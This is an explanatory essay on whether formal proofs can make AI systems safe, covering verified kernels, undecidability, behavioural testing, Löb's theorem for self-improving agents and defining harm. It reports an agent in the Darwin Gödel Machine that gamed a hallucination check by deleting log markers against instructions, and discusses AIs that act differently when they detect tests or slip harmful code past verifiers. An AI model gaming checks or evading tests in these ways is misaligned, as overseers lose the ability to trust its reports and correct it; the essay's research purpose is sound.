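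In *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, Klein hopes to use seL4, a small verified kernel, to gain assurance about systems of around a million lines of code. The verified part of seL4 would be less than 1 percent of such a system. The kernel keeps the other components apart, so a bug in a car's music player, for example, couldn't affect the brakes. Developers would then need proofs only for the kernel and the few components that could do serious harm.

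An AI could run in a compartment of this kind even if nobody could prove anything useful about its neural network. The kernel would limit which files and devices the AI could reach. But it wouldn't limit what the AI wrote to users through a permitted channel, and those messages could cause much of the harm an AI might do.

### If something is looking for the unproved part

The probabilities in a safety case usually describe accidents, and they can be badly wrong if someone is trying to cause a failure. Suppose an unproved component fails on one input in a billion. With a million random inputs a day, it will fail about once every three years. An attacker who finds the input can make the component fail at any time, including when the backup is out of order.

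This is why Tegmark and Omohundro want more than verified components. They call for a "security mindset", in which designs stay safe even against a hostile AI. In *we can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), posted on his website, Omohundro had already presented proof as the best current way to guarantee safety. From a security point of view, an attacker can also use a published list of assumptions to decide where to look for flaws. Fonseca and colleagues found their 16 bugs largely by examining such assumptions, and a powerful AI could presumably search much faster.

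A hostile AI that writes software could also introduce faults in behavior the specification doesn't cover. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* examined such gaps in an experiment with simulated attackers. These gaps can let altered code pass verification even though ordinary tests reject it. Tests are useful here because they may check something the specification omits, though an AI that knew the tests could try to satisfy them too.

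Extending the proofs would leave an attacker with fewer targets, as it did when the seL4 team extended theirs so that the compiler no longer had to be trusted. But the seL4 project says some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and this applies to Tegmark and Omohundro's secure hardware too. The practical disagreement is therefore about how much to prove, which depends partly on how capable the adversary is. Human experts failed to break DARPA's verified helicopter software, which is good evidence that it can resist human attackers but weaker evidence that it could resist a superhuman one.

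The case also depends on whether people can recover from the first failure. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky imagined that 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked an argument that an AI was Friendly. He still put the chance of a bad outcome above 90 percent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them. The developers of CompCert and Verdi could fix their systems after others reported bugs. If an AI's first serious failure were irreversible, as Yudkowsky fears, testing the unproved parts would be much less reassuring. But a more complete proof would also need a correct specification and world model from the start.

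## Whether undecidability rules out a proof of safety

A famous result in computer science shows that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the program will ever do a given thing, such as harm someone. This limit applies to methods that must work for all programs, so it does not rule out a proof about the one program an engineer has to verify. Some researchers nonetheless conclude from it that nobody could verify an advanced AI, and it can seem to conflict with even the modest plan of proving a few components.

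### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The *halting problem* is to work out from a program's text and input whether the program will finish or run forever. Running a program that finishes will eventually show that it does, but a program still running after a year might finish the next day or never.

In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If someone had such an algorithm, H, they could write a program G that reads the text of any program p and uses H to predict whether p would stop if it received its own text as input. G then runs forever if H predicts that p would stop, and stops if H predicts that p would run forever. When G receives its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about at least one program.

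Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1951. *Rice's theorem* shows that every yes-or-no question about what a program does is undecidable, unless the answer is the same for all programs. For example, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it ever prints a 7. Questions about a program's text can be much easier to answer. Anyone can check whether the text contains a 7.

### From halting to harm

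The case of safety is simple enough to work out directly. Take any computation C, and write this program for a water tank whose valve starts shut:

> Run C. If C finishes, open the valve and leave it open.

The valve opens only if C halts, and the tank can then overflow, so the program is safe exactly when C never halts. An algorithm that sorted all programs into safe and unsafe would have to sort every program of this form and would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

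Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this argument to AI. They assume a very favourable case, in which people have already written, in a precise programming language, control strategies that would keep everyone from harm. They then define a function Harm(R, D) that returns whether running program R on data D will harm humans. No algorithm computes this function for every R and D, so they conclude that containing a superintelligence is an incomputable problem. But *On Controllability of AI* points out that they prove this only for arbitrary programs.

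### Why an engineer can still prove one program safe

The halting problem doesn't prevent an algorithm from being right about some programs, as *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes. The controller that closes the tank's valve at 92 litres is a single program, and its proof of safety is less than a page long.

Yudkowsky replied in 2006 that engineers build chips that multiply reliably even though, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can tell for every program or circuit design of unlimited size whether it multiplies numbers correctly. Engineers can do this because they choose a design that they can understand and check, rather than picking one at random and then asking what it does.

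The two programs below show how much the choice matters. The second adapts an example from *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026).

- The idle program sends "close" every second, forever.
- The Goldbach program checks one even number a second, starting from 4, and sends "close" after each. If it finds a number that isn't the sum of two primes, it sends "open" from then on.

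The idle program is safe because it never sends "open", which a verifier can confirm from a single line of code. The Goldbach program is hardly longer, but it is safe only if every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach proposed this in 1742, and it is still an open problem. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint from 4 December (Karazoupis, 2026), treats it as a conjecture. Mathematicians have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, so if the program tests one even number a second, the tank is safe for at least 60 billion years, but nobody can yet prove that it is safe forever.

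A program with no safety proof today may have one later. In September 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker version of Goldbach's conjecture, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026). In this version the two numbers needn't be prime, but each must have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. A program that opened the valve only on finding an exception to this version is now provably safe. So is one that opened it only on finding a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge proved with Anthropic's model Claude in November.

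Anyone who received a certificate for the Goldbach program would still have to read the statement it proved. Karazoupis deliberately misstated the conjecture in Lean by using a subtraction that never goes below zero. Because 6 − 20 then counts as 0, the pair 3 + 3 passes as a sum for 20 and for every other even number from 6 upward. All six kernel checks accepted the proof. When Karazoupis tested the pair on 999,998 even numbers, it was wrong for 999,997 of them. This specification error has nothing to do with undecidability.

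### Whether generality is the problem

A stronger claim is that the theorems rule out proofs for the most capable systems. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that an AI can't be both maximally general and maximally certifiable. If people let the AI modify itself, they have to verify that each change preserves safety, which is also undecidable. If they have a more capable AI supervise it, they have to verify the supervisor. The paper also argues that no checker can be sound (never approving an unsafe program), complete (approving every safe one) and fast enough to use, all at once.

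This seems right for a checker that must decide whether each possible program is safe. But it doesn't rule out a sound, fast checker that approves only some of the safe programs.

Generality alone doesn't make safety unprovable. An interpreter for an ordinary programming language can run any computation, but if it has no instruction that sends a signal to a water valve, no program it runs can open the valve and flood the kitchen. A proof becomes difficult when a general system also has access to something dangerous and must sometimes use it, as most useful AI agents do.

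### What a gatekeeper can confirm

Pérez-Acle, a researcher at Universidad San Sebastián in Chile, works out more precisely what the theorems leave possible. He imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides, from the code, whether each program may run. The gatekeeper is given the exact rules and has no time limit, but it must back every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

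He calls a category of programs *confirmable* if some procedure eventually confirms every program in the category and never confirms one outside it. The procedure may run forever on programs outside the category. His results for three rules are as follows:

| Rule | Violations confirmable? | Compliance confirmable? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
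| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these rules, within a fixed time limit | Yes | Yes |

The gatekeeper can confirm that a program breaks the prohibition by running it and waiting for the forbidden action. If the action occurs at step 5,000, the number 5,000 is the certificate, because anyone can run the program that far and check.

A gatekeeper cannot, however, confirm compliance for every safe program. If it could, it could confirm every safe program of the form "run C, then open the valve". Such a program is safe only if C never halts, so the gatekeeper would also be confirming that C never halts. It could then run this procedure alongside C and wait for one of them to finish, which would solve the halting problem, and that is impossible.

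With confidentiality, even a leak may be impossible to confirm. Suppose a program publishes a 0 immediately if the secret is 0, but runs C before publishing the 0 if the secret is 1. If C halts, the program publishes a 0 in both cases and nothing leaks. If C never halts, the program publishes nothing when the secret is 1, so its output reveals the secret. Confirming the leak therefore requires confirming that C never halts. Pérez-Acle assumes that an observer sees what a program publishes but not when, so the observer cannot tell a slow program from one that never publishes.

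Similarly, watching a program run may neither confirm nor rule out that it answers every request. A program that has answered a thousand requests may ignore the next one, and one that hasn't answered a request yet may still do so.

More generally, Pérez-Acle proves that compliance with a rule about visible behaviour can be confirmed only if a finite record can establish it, whatever the program does later. He suggests writing rules in this form where possible, for example by requiring a program to publish a signed statement before it acts. Compliance is then easier to confirm, but the rule guarantees less, because a program can publish the statement and then do harm.

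Every sound checker also fails to certify some safe program that is only a little longer than the checker. The program contains a copy of the checker and uses it to search for a certificate of the program's own safety. If it finds one, it performs the forbidden action. A sound checker can't accept such a certificate, so the program searches forever, does nothing forbidden and is safe. Pérez-Acle built these programs for four simple checkers, and each was about 940 characters longer than its checker. None of the checkers certified its program, and none of the programs did anything forbidden in 100,000 steps.

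This comes closest to showing that a particular program has no proof of safety. However, the argument in the last paragraph that the program is safe should convince anyone who knows that the checker is sound. They could add the program to the approved list, but the enlarged checker would then fail to approve a different safe program.

### What a time limit changes

People seldom need a guarantee that lasts forever. If a program may run for at most T steps and the number of requests is also limited, each of the three rules becomes decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps and see what happens.

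Pérez-Acle proves that a checker can't always save time by analysing a program's code instead of running it. He constructs a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. If the checker finishes early enough for the program to act within T steps, the prediction is wrong. A checker that is right about every program must therefore sometimes take T steps itself, to within a constant factor.

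He tried this on eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the full limit was always right. The other seven were wrong every time about the programs written against them. One of those seven checkers ran the program for half the limit, and another searched the code for the forbidden instruction.

Finite memory helps in theory as well. A machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states, so after that many steps it must have stopped or repeated a state. If it repeats one without any new input, it will loop forever. But 300 bits, enough for about 38 characters of text, allow 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

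These bounds apply to the programs that are hardest to check. A checker can be much faster on most programs if it is allowed to leave the rest undecided.

### A list that is good enough

A gatekeeper doesn't need a verdict on every program. Let P be the set of permitted programs, O the programs it is obliged to admit, and A the programs it actually admits. It does its job if

> O ⊆ A ⊆ P

The gatekeeper must admit every program in O and none outside P. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can do this, and always reach a decision, exactly when some decidable list A contains all of O and nothing outside P. No such list exists if the gatekeeper must admit every safe program. But if it only has to admit programs of a simple form, such as those that load a number and return it, it can recognise them from their text.

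Some systems already work this way. The Linux kernel accepts small extension programs, called eBPF programs, only if a verifier can prove them safe. Proof-carrying code works similarly.

A gatekeeper can also change a program instead of judging it. For example, adding the override that closes the valve at 92 litres would make even the Goldbach program safe. This works because the override can measure the water level and act in time. Writing a rule to detect every kind of harm an AI might cause would be much harder.

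### How often ordinary programs cause trouble

To find out how common the difficult cases are, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple model computer, 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6 percent were unsafe. He then applied a test that runs a program for a fixed number of steps and approves it if it has done nothing forbidden by then.

With 8 steps, the test wrongly approved 30.2 percent of the unsafe 24-instruction programs. That share fell to 2.9 percent with 16 steps and 0.2 percent with 32. Across programs of all lengths, the test wrongly approved only two unsafe programs with 64 steps and none with 128 or more. These figures exclude programs whose true status was unknown.

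However long the confidentiality test ran, it still wrongly rejected up to 0.37 percent of the compliant programs. All the wrongly rejected programs that were examined published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one copy was always ahead when the test stopped.

Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". That is reassuring about accidents, but much less so about a capable AI trying to get a harmful program approved, because it could delay the harmful step until after the test. The Goldbach program passed the same kind of test at every length up to a million steps. Random programs of 24 instructions are also a poor guide to the software that AI agents write, and he doesn't offer his figures as an estimate for real agents.

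### What behaviour alone can reveal

All of this assumes that the gatekeeper can read the code. Most tests of AI systems look only at behaviour, which has a limit of its own. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers an AI that can pick up clues about whether it is being tested, such as the format of a question. He makes three assumptions:

1. The testers see the AI's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
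2. The AI's behaviour may depend on the clues.
3. At least two possible AIs behave identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere.

No test of this kind can therefore tell those two AIs apart. The theorem depends mainly on the third assumption, so it matters only to the extent that this assumption is realistic. The assumption is fairly realistic for a large neural network, which can learn many different rules that fit the same test results.

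To illustrate the problem, Santos-Grueiro uses two simulated agents that have to cross a grid without falling into lava. Blue guardrails always mark the bridge in the tests, but only half the time in use. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while the other takes a risky short cut whenever it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 simulated runs under test conditions, the careful agent failed 0.009 percent of the time and the other 0.008 percent. Under conditions of use, the rates were 0.024 percent and 48.381 percent.

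More testing of the same kind wouldn't have helped, but tests without the guardrails would have. Santos-Grueiro also gives a bound on how much an AI's behaviour can change between testing and use:

> V ≤ √(2I)

Here I is how much information, in bits, the AI's observations give about whether it is in a test. V is the largest difference this can make to the probability of any action. If I is 0.005, an action can be at most 10 percentage points more likely in use than in testing. If the AI has no clues, I is zero and the AI behaves the same way in both. Testers can therefore learn more by making tests resemble real use, though removing every clue may be hard.

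This is a limit on information. Even with unlimited computing power, the testers couldn't distinguish two AIs that gave identical answers. Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper, by contrast, has all the relevant information, including the code and the exact rules, but no procedure that can always reach a verdict from it.

A proof can avoid the limit on behavioural tests. If a program contains an instruction to misbehave when no guardrails are present, a verifier can find it without running the program. Santos-Grueiro likewise recommends looking inside AI systems, though he doesn't claim that current methods can provide guarantees. His theorem is therefore better read as an argument for attempting proofs than against them.

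### The price of a sound checker

Undecidability implies only that a sound checker for a general programming language must fail to approve some safe programs, and how many depends on the checker. The simplest rule Pérez-Acle tried approves a program only if it contains no forbidden action. Among tiny models, this rule approved 71.9 percent of the safe ones with three states but only 47.3 percent of those with five. More careful methods settled the safety of 98.2 percent of the 483,641 programs with up to four instructions and were never wrong.

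Percentages like these are not very informative about AI, however. The proof for the seL4 kernel is valuable even if almost no other possible program has one. Similarly, a checker that rejected almost every safe program would be good enough if it accepted one AI that people wanted to use. Accepting 99 percent of safe programs would not help if all the capable AIs were in the other 1 percent.

Neither Turing's theorem nor Rice's helps to decide which of these is closer to the truth. Wilson's experience in 2005 was discouraging, because his requirements at first seemed to exclude every powerful technique he knew. But programmers can rewrite an eBPF program until the verifier accepts it, and the designers of an AI might do the same if they wrote it by hand.

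Today's AI systems are mostly trained neural networks, which nobody can rewrite in this way. But a typical network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each word or number it produces, so an exactly stated question about a single output is decidable. Undecidability becomes relevant again when the network runs in a loop, with tools and no limit on time or memory. If developers set such limits, the difficulty is how much computation the check takes.

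## Whether an AI can prove that its successor is safe

Each proof so far has been about one fixed program. An AI that rewrites itself becomes a different program each time, so an old proof may no longer apply to it. In 2006, Yudkowsky hoped that the AI itself would prove that each rewrite preserved its goals, because small chances of error would otherwise add up. A design from 2003 shows what such proofs involve, and a theorem from 1955 shows why they are hard to get.

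### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. It has a utility function u, a formula for how well things are going, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. An ordinary problem-solving program deals with the outside world while a proof searcher runs alongside it:

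1. The searcher tries out small programs that write proofs and propose rewrites.
2. A proof can grow only by an axiom, a valid inference or a recorded observation of the machine's own state.
3. The machine checks whether the last line of the proof has the form "u(switch to the rewrite at time t) > u(keep searching)".
4. If it does, and there is still time before t, the machine runs the rewrite. This may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

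The value of continuing to search includes any better rewrites the machine might find later. The machine therefore switches to a new rewrite only if it can prove that waiting for a better one isn't worthwhile, and Schmidhuber calls such a switch globally optimal.

The proof depends on the machine's axioms, which describe its hardware, its starting code, its rewards and costs, the ways the environment might behave and the utility function itself. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they also need to be true. Suppose one axiom is that the water tank's valve shuts within 3 seconds, when it really takes 5. The axioms are still consistent, but the machine could prove that a rewrite is an improvement when it actually floods the kitchen.

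The machine also ignores any improvement it can't prove, and finding a proof may take far too long. The search time is roughly the running time of the right proof-writing program divided by the chance of picking that program at random. Suppose the program runs for 1,000 steps and consists of 20 instructions, each from a set of 10. The search then takes about 10²³ steps, or a little over a day on a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second. With 30 instructions, it takes the same computer about 30 million years.

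People often asked Schmidhuber what stops a Gödel machine from damaging itself in a later rewrite of its own code. He answers that the machine makes the first rewrite only if it can prove that the rewrite is useful, taking all later rewrites into account. But the later versions will also act on proofs, so the machine has to prove something about what those proofs will lead them to do.

### Löb's theorem and the obstacle

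Let T be a formal theory that includes basic arithmetic, and let □P mean "T proves P". T can express this because mathematicians can encode proofs as numbers. Martin Löb proved the following:

> If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

A theory can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it can also prove. This is surprising, because the implication looks harmless.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency:

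1. Suppose T proves □P → P. Add "P is false" to T as an axiom, and call the new theory T*.
2. T* proves that T doesn't prove P, because P would otherwise be true.
3. If T doesn't prove P, adding "P is false" to it can't cause a contradiction. So T* proves that T* is consistent.
4. By Gödel's result, T* is then inconsistent. This means that "P is false" contradicts T, so T proves P.

Now suppose an AI controls the water tank and takes an action only if T proves the action safe. It is considering whether to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule.

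1. The AI can read the successor's code, so it can prove "if the successor takes action b, then T proves that b is safe".
2. To approve the successor, it needs to prove "if the successor takes action b, then b is safe".
3. The missing step is □(b is safe) → (b is safe), for every action b that the successor might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that T already proves safe.

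If T proved the missing step for every action, it would also prove that opening the valve and leaving it open is safe. That is false, so if T's axioms are true, T can't prove the step for every action.

The AI could still approve the successor if it could work out all of the successor's actions in advance and prove each one safe. But that is rarely possible if the successor is more capable, according to an abstract for a research grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on AI safety. The AI can reason about a more capable successor only in general terms, based on its design.

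The AI in the example already requires every rewrite to come with a proof of its safety, so imposing that rule would not remove the difficulty. Löb's theorem means that the AI can't find the proof by relying on the successor's reasoning.

The obstacle disappears if the proof doesn't depend on the successor's reasoning. If a fixed override closes the valve at 92 litres, the AI can prove that any successor behind the override is safe, however the successor chooses its actions. The obstacle matters for dangers that no simple override can prevent.

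### A weaker theory in each generation

A theory can't prove that everything it proves is true, but a stronger theory can prove this about a weaker one. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ with an added axiom that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An AI that uses T₂ can approve a successor that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The AI that uses T₀ can't approve a successor that uses any of these theories.

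An AI that starts with T₁₀₀₀ can therefore go through only 1,000 rewrites. Its designers could start with a billion instead, so in practice the limit may not matter much. But each version can prove less than the previous one. Starting with an infinitely strong theory doesn't remove the limit. Even if the AI's theory justifies trusting every Tₙ, the AI still has to choose a particular n for its successor, which can then go through only n rewrites.

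In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff looked for AI designs that could approve successors like themselves without this loss. They called these designs *tiling agents* because each could repeat like a tile in a pattern. Their paper, which MIRI still lists as a draft, named the Löbian obstacle and discussed several partial ways around it.

Benja Fallenstein of MIRI found an endless sequence of theories with true axioms, each of which proves the next one consistent. Consistency is weaker than truth, but it is enough to trust a proof that a program obeys a rule of the form "never do this" in a fully specified, deterministic model. If the program broke the rule, running it would reveal the violation, and the theory could prove that the violation occurs. A theory that had also proved the program safe would therefore be inconsistent.

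Another method keeps the theory the same and limits what each version of the AI has to trust. The theory contains a symbol k for an unspecified number of steps. Whenever the theory proves that a statement holds for k steps, it may conclude that the statement holds for k − 1 steps. The AI takes one safe step itself and trusts its successor for k − 1 more, which makes k in total. Since k can be any whole number, the guarantee covers any finite period. However, a note by Fallenstein in the same year showed that one form of this method still loses mathematical strength.

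Too much trust causes a different problem, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an AI's goal is that someone eventually presses a button. It proves that its successor will either press the button or pass the job to another successor that will, so it has no reason to press it now. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

### Proof assistants and probabilities

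Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) tried to implement some of this in working software. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, they used HOL, a family of proof assistants based on higher-order logic. If someone shows in HOL that HOL proves a statement, their tool can derive the statement itself, which is the step that Löb's theorem blocks. To justify this step, they assume that certain very large infinite sets exist, an assumption HOL can't prove. They can justify the step this way only once, because the version of HOL they reason about lacks the assumption.

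With an infinite series of such assumptions, Fallenstein and Kumar can repeat the step. They intended to use this to verify a system that replaces itself, including the part that does the replacing, while always keeping some safety property. Kumar later told the Future of Life Institute that proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection had been a massive undertaking. He said the team had built "a lot of the requisite infrastructure" and better understood what a proof and a prototype agent would require.

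*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that gives mathematical statements probabilities rather than certainty, and improves those probabilities as it computes for longer. They work like prices in a betting market where no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

Such an algorithm, called a logical inductor, eventually comes to trust its own later beliefs. For a statement φ, this means roughly that

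> P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > 0.95) ≥ 0.95

The inductor may currently give φ a low probability. But its current probability for φ, conditional on its later giving φ a probability above 95 percent, is at least about 95 percent.

A self-referential sentence shows how this avoids paradox. Let φ be "the inductor's later probability for φ will be below 0.5". If the inductor assumes that its later probability will be exactly 0.5, it gives φ a very low probability, because φ would then be false. If it assumes only that the later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives φ a probability of about 0.5. As *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains, the inductor's trust in its later beliefs depends on knowing them only to limited precision.

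This improves on the deductive version because the later inductor runs the same algorithm and needn't become weaker. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, and nobody can say in advance when the trust becomes reliable. The algorithm also needs far too much computation to be practical. Most importantly, the result is about the beliefs the same inductor will hold after more thinking, whereas an AI's successor might have a new design and would have to choose actions.

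Some researchers now prefer approaches based on probability. In a reply to *seeking collaborators*, a call for help with research on tiling agents, one of them reports having "lost interest in the Löbian approach" because probabilistic results seem strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious.

### Keeping a goal and choosing a good one

All these methods are meant to preserve an AI's goal or safety rule, whatever it is. In *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent*, Goertzel (2010) called an AI *steadfast* if it pursues the same goals over a long period, and treated this as a separate problem from giving it beneficial goals. He thought steadfastness was probably the easier problem, if some parts of the AI could never change.

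In his design, a fixed program keeps searching for better versions of the rest of the AI, and a separate evaluator judges how well each possible future meets the goal. He expected that someone could prove the system would keep this structure, assuming the evaluator works correctly and nobody tampers with the hardware, but he only sketched the argument. He thought the hard part was building an evaluator that still serves the intent of the original goal as the world changes.

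Even an AI that keeps a good goal may not bring about a good outcome. Goertzel imagines an extreme case in which aliens destroy any planet that produces a sufficiently intelligent being. An AI there could bring about a disaster just by becoming that intelligent, even if it kept its good goals.

### A claim that no algorithm can certify rewrites

Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* draws a stronger conclusion from Rice's theorem. Its theorem concerns a rule Φ that turns any program into its successor. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether Φ preserves that program's safety status, meaning that a safe program stays safe and an unsafe one stays unsafe. The paper concludes that a system can be certified to remain safe only if its behaviour has stopped changing.

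The result depends mainly on the assumption that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. If instead the AI controlling the tank can rewrite its planning code every day but can't change the override at 92 litres, its behaviour can keep changing forever and a single proof covers every version. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the rewrites can avoid the theorem, though it reduces the AI's ability to improve itself. The conclusion therefore applies to unrestricted rewriting, which a cautious designer would not allow.

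The paper also states that even if people know a program is safe, no algorithm can tell whether its successor will be. This doesn't follow from the theorem. In the paper's example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and Φ turns each program into one that gives no answer for any input except possibly 0. Every safe program therefore has an unsafe successor, so an algorithm that always replies "unsafe" is right every time.

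For some other rewriting rules, no algorithm can decide whether a safe program's successor is also safe. Suppose each current program announces a computation C and keeps the valve shut, while its successor runs C and opens the valve permanently if C finishes. All the current programs are safe, but a successor is safe only if its C never finishes, so an algorithm that could identify the safe successors would solve the halting problem.

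Gumbau Mezquita's theorem about AIs that supervise other AIs assumes that each supervisor also rewrites itself in ways that may make it unsafe, so it doesn't cover a fixed proof checker. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a fixed supervisor can be fooled because it sees only a finite sample of behaviour. This is a fair objection to testing, but a proof checker doesn't rely on samples of behaviour.

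Löb's theorem is the more serious difficulty for Yudkowsky's plan. It applies even to one carefully chosen AI that makes only the rewrites it has proved safe.

### Self-improvement without proof

Recent systems that rewrite themselves mostly rely on tests. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) took up Schmidhuber's idea but dropped the proofs, because proving that most changes are beneficial is "impossible in practice". For example, giving a coding agent another tool might help or confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained, and nobody has axioms from which to prove which will happen.

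The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent, made up of a language model and some code for using it. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. The agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and archives it if it can still edit code. The language model and the rules for choosing agents never change.

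After 80 rounds, the best agents did much better than the original:

| Test | Original agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, tasks from existing Python projects | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, tasks in several programming languages | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench with a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The system did worse when the agent making the edits stayed fixed, or when each agent had to build on the latest version. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. A Gödel machine would have made those changes only if it could prove that they would lead to better results later, so requiring proof might have prevented some of the progress.

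The tests measured programming ability, not safety. Zhang and colleagues warn that changes made only to raise a test score could introduce vulnerabilities, and that repeated rewriting could amplify them. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and kept a record of every change. They found no sign of harmful behaviour, but said scaled-up versions of the work could be unsafe.

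One of their experiments shows how a test can go wrong. The language model sometimes falsely reported using a tool and made up the result, so the researchers scored agents on how well they prevented this, using special markers in the logs to detect it. After only two rewrites in its lineage, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, against instructions, so that the detector no longer worked. It did this even though the researchers had hidden the detection code, and such cheating was more common when agents could see the code.

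A proof alone wouldn't have prevented this. If a Gödel machine's utility function were the same score, the machine could correctly prove that removing the markers would raise that score. The error is in the specification, and a proof would only make the machine more certain to get the perfect score.

Three other self-rewriting systems also accept rewrites without requiring a formal proof. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two that can change even their procedure for making changes: Gödel Agent, which came before the Darwin Gödel Machine, and Hyperagents, which came after it. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026), Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, question whether the agents with the best scores also produce the best later versions. Their system therefore guides the search with a measure based on an agent and its descendants, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern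 Agentic Systems* (2026).

Zhang and colleagues propose exploring an unchangeable part of the system that could evaluate the rest and halt it. Such a part might be small enough to verify by mathematical proof, as engineers did with seL4. Löb's theorem would not be an obstacle because the proof would not rely on the successor's reasoning. But the designers would still have to specify when this part should halt the system.

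## Whether harm can be defined formally

Someone who builds a component to halt an AI has to specify when it should act. If the condition is that the AI is about to do harm, no verifier can check it until someone defines harm mathematically. A mistake in that step could be either a technical failure, where the code doesn't do what its programmers think it does, or a philosophical failure, where it does what they meant but that was the wrong thing, a distinction Yudkowsky drew in 2006.

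His example of philosophical failure is a well-meaning programmer who builds an AI to establish communism, or some other favourite political system. The programmer wants people to be happier and richer, believes communism will achieve this, and programs in the means instead of the end. If the belief is false, the AI can't reconsider. A proof wouldn't help, because it would only show that the AI follows its instructions.

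A proof can rule out technical failure only where someone has written the intention down. The formula "the level is always below 100 litres" states exactly what a household wants from the water level, so it makes sense to prove that the controller satisfies it. Nobody has a formula like this for "make people happy", so it is tempting to let a machine learn the idea from examples. Yudkowsky used a proposal to do this as his example of technical failure, and the person who proposed it objected.

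### Hibbard, Yudkowsky and the smiling faces

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed giving intelligent machines "unconditional love for all humans" instead of laws to obey. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build this ability permanently into more intelligent machines, which would get a reward when people were happy and a penalty when they weren't.

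Yudkowsky compared this to a story, possibly apocryphal, about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It correctly sorted 100 photos it had never seen, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed tanks on cloudy days and empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence with Hibbard's values might similarly fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiley faces.

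Hibbard replied on 5 June 2006 that he had never proposed using the army's kind of network. He wrote that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognise expressions better than people do and would not mistake a tiny picture for a person. He had also changed his design in 2004 so that one part of the AI keeps learning what human happiness is and gets its reward when people agree with it. Another part learns how to act and gets its reward when people are happy by the first part's current standard.

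The next day, Yudkowsky answered that the problem affects supervised learning in general, meaning any method that learns from examples people have labelled. While the AI is weak, it can't make billions of tiny smiley faces, so nobody labels them "not a smile". Once it can make them, it is too late to correct it. He saw no relevant difference between the 2001 and 2004 designs.

On 7 June, Hibbard asked him whether he was claiming that reinforcement learning must fail to produce intelligence, or that it can produce intelligence but must fail to produce friendliness. Hibbard argued that the smiley faces didn't show a general problem, because the example assumed an AI that was intelligent overall but absurdly bad at recognising people. He also gave up the idea of fixing the recogniser permanently, and listed six conditions for a fair test of his proposal. These included that the AI should count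 dead people as maximally unhappy, so that it has no reason to kill unhappy ones, and that it should combine people's happiness in a way that doesn't reward it for changing the size of the population, such as averaging.

These conditions repair a specification, but they can cause new errors. If the dead stay in the average forever at the lowest score, every birth eventually lowers the average unless the AI can prevent death. The AI might then have a reason to stop people having children.

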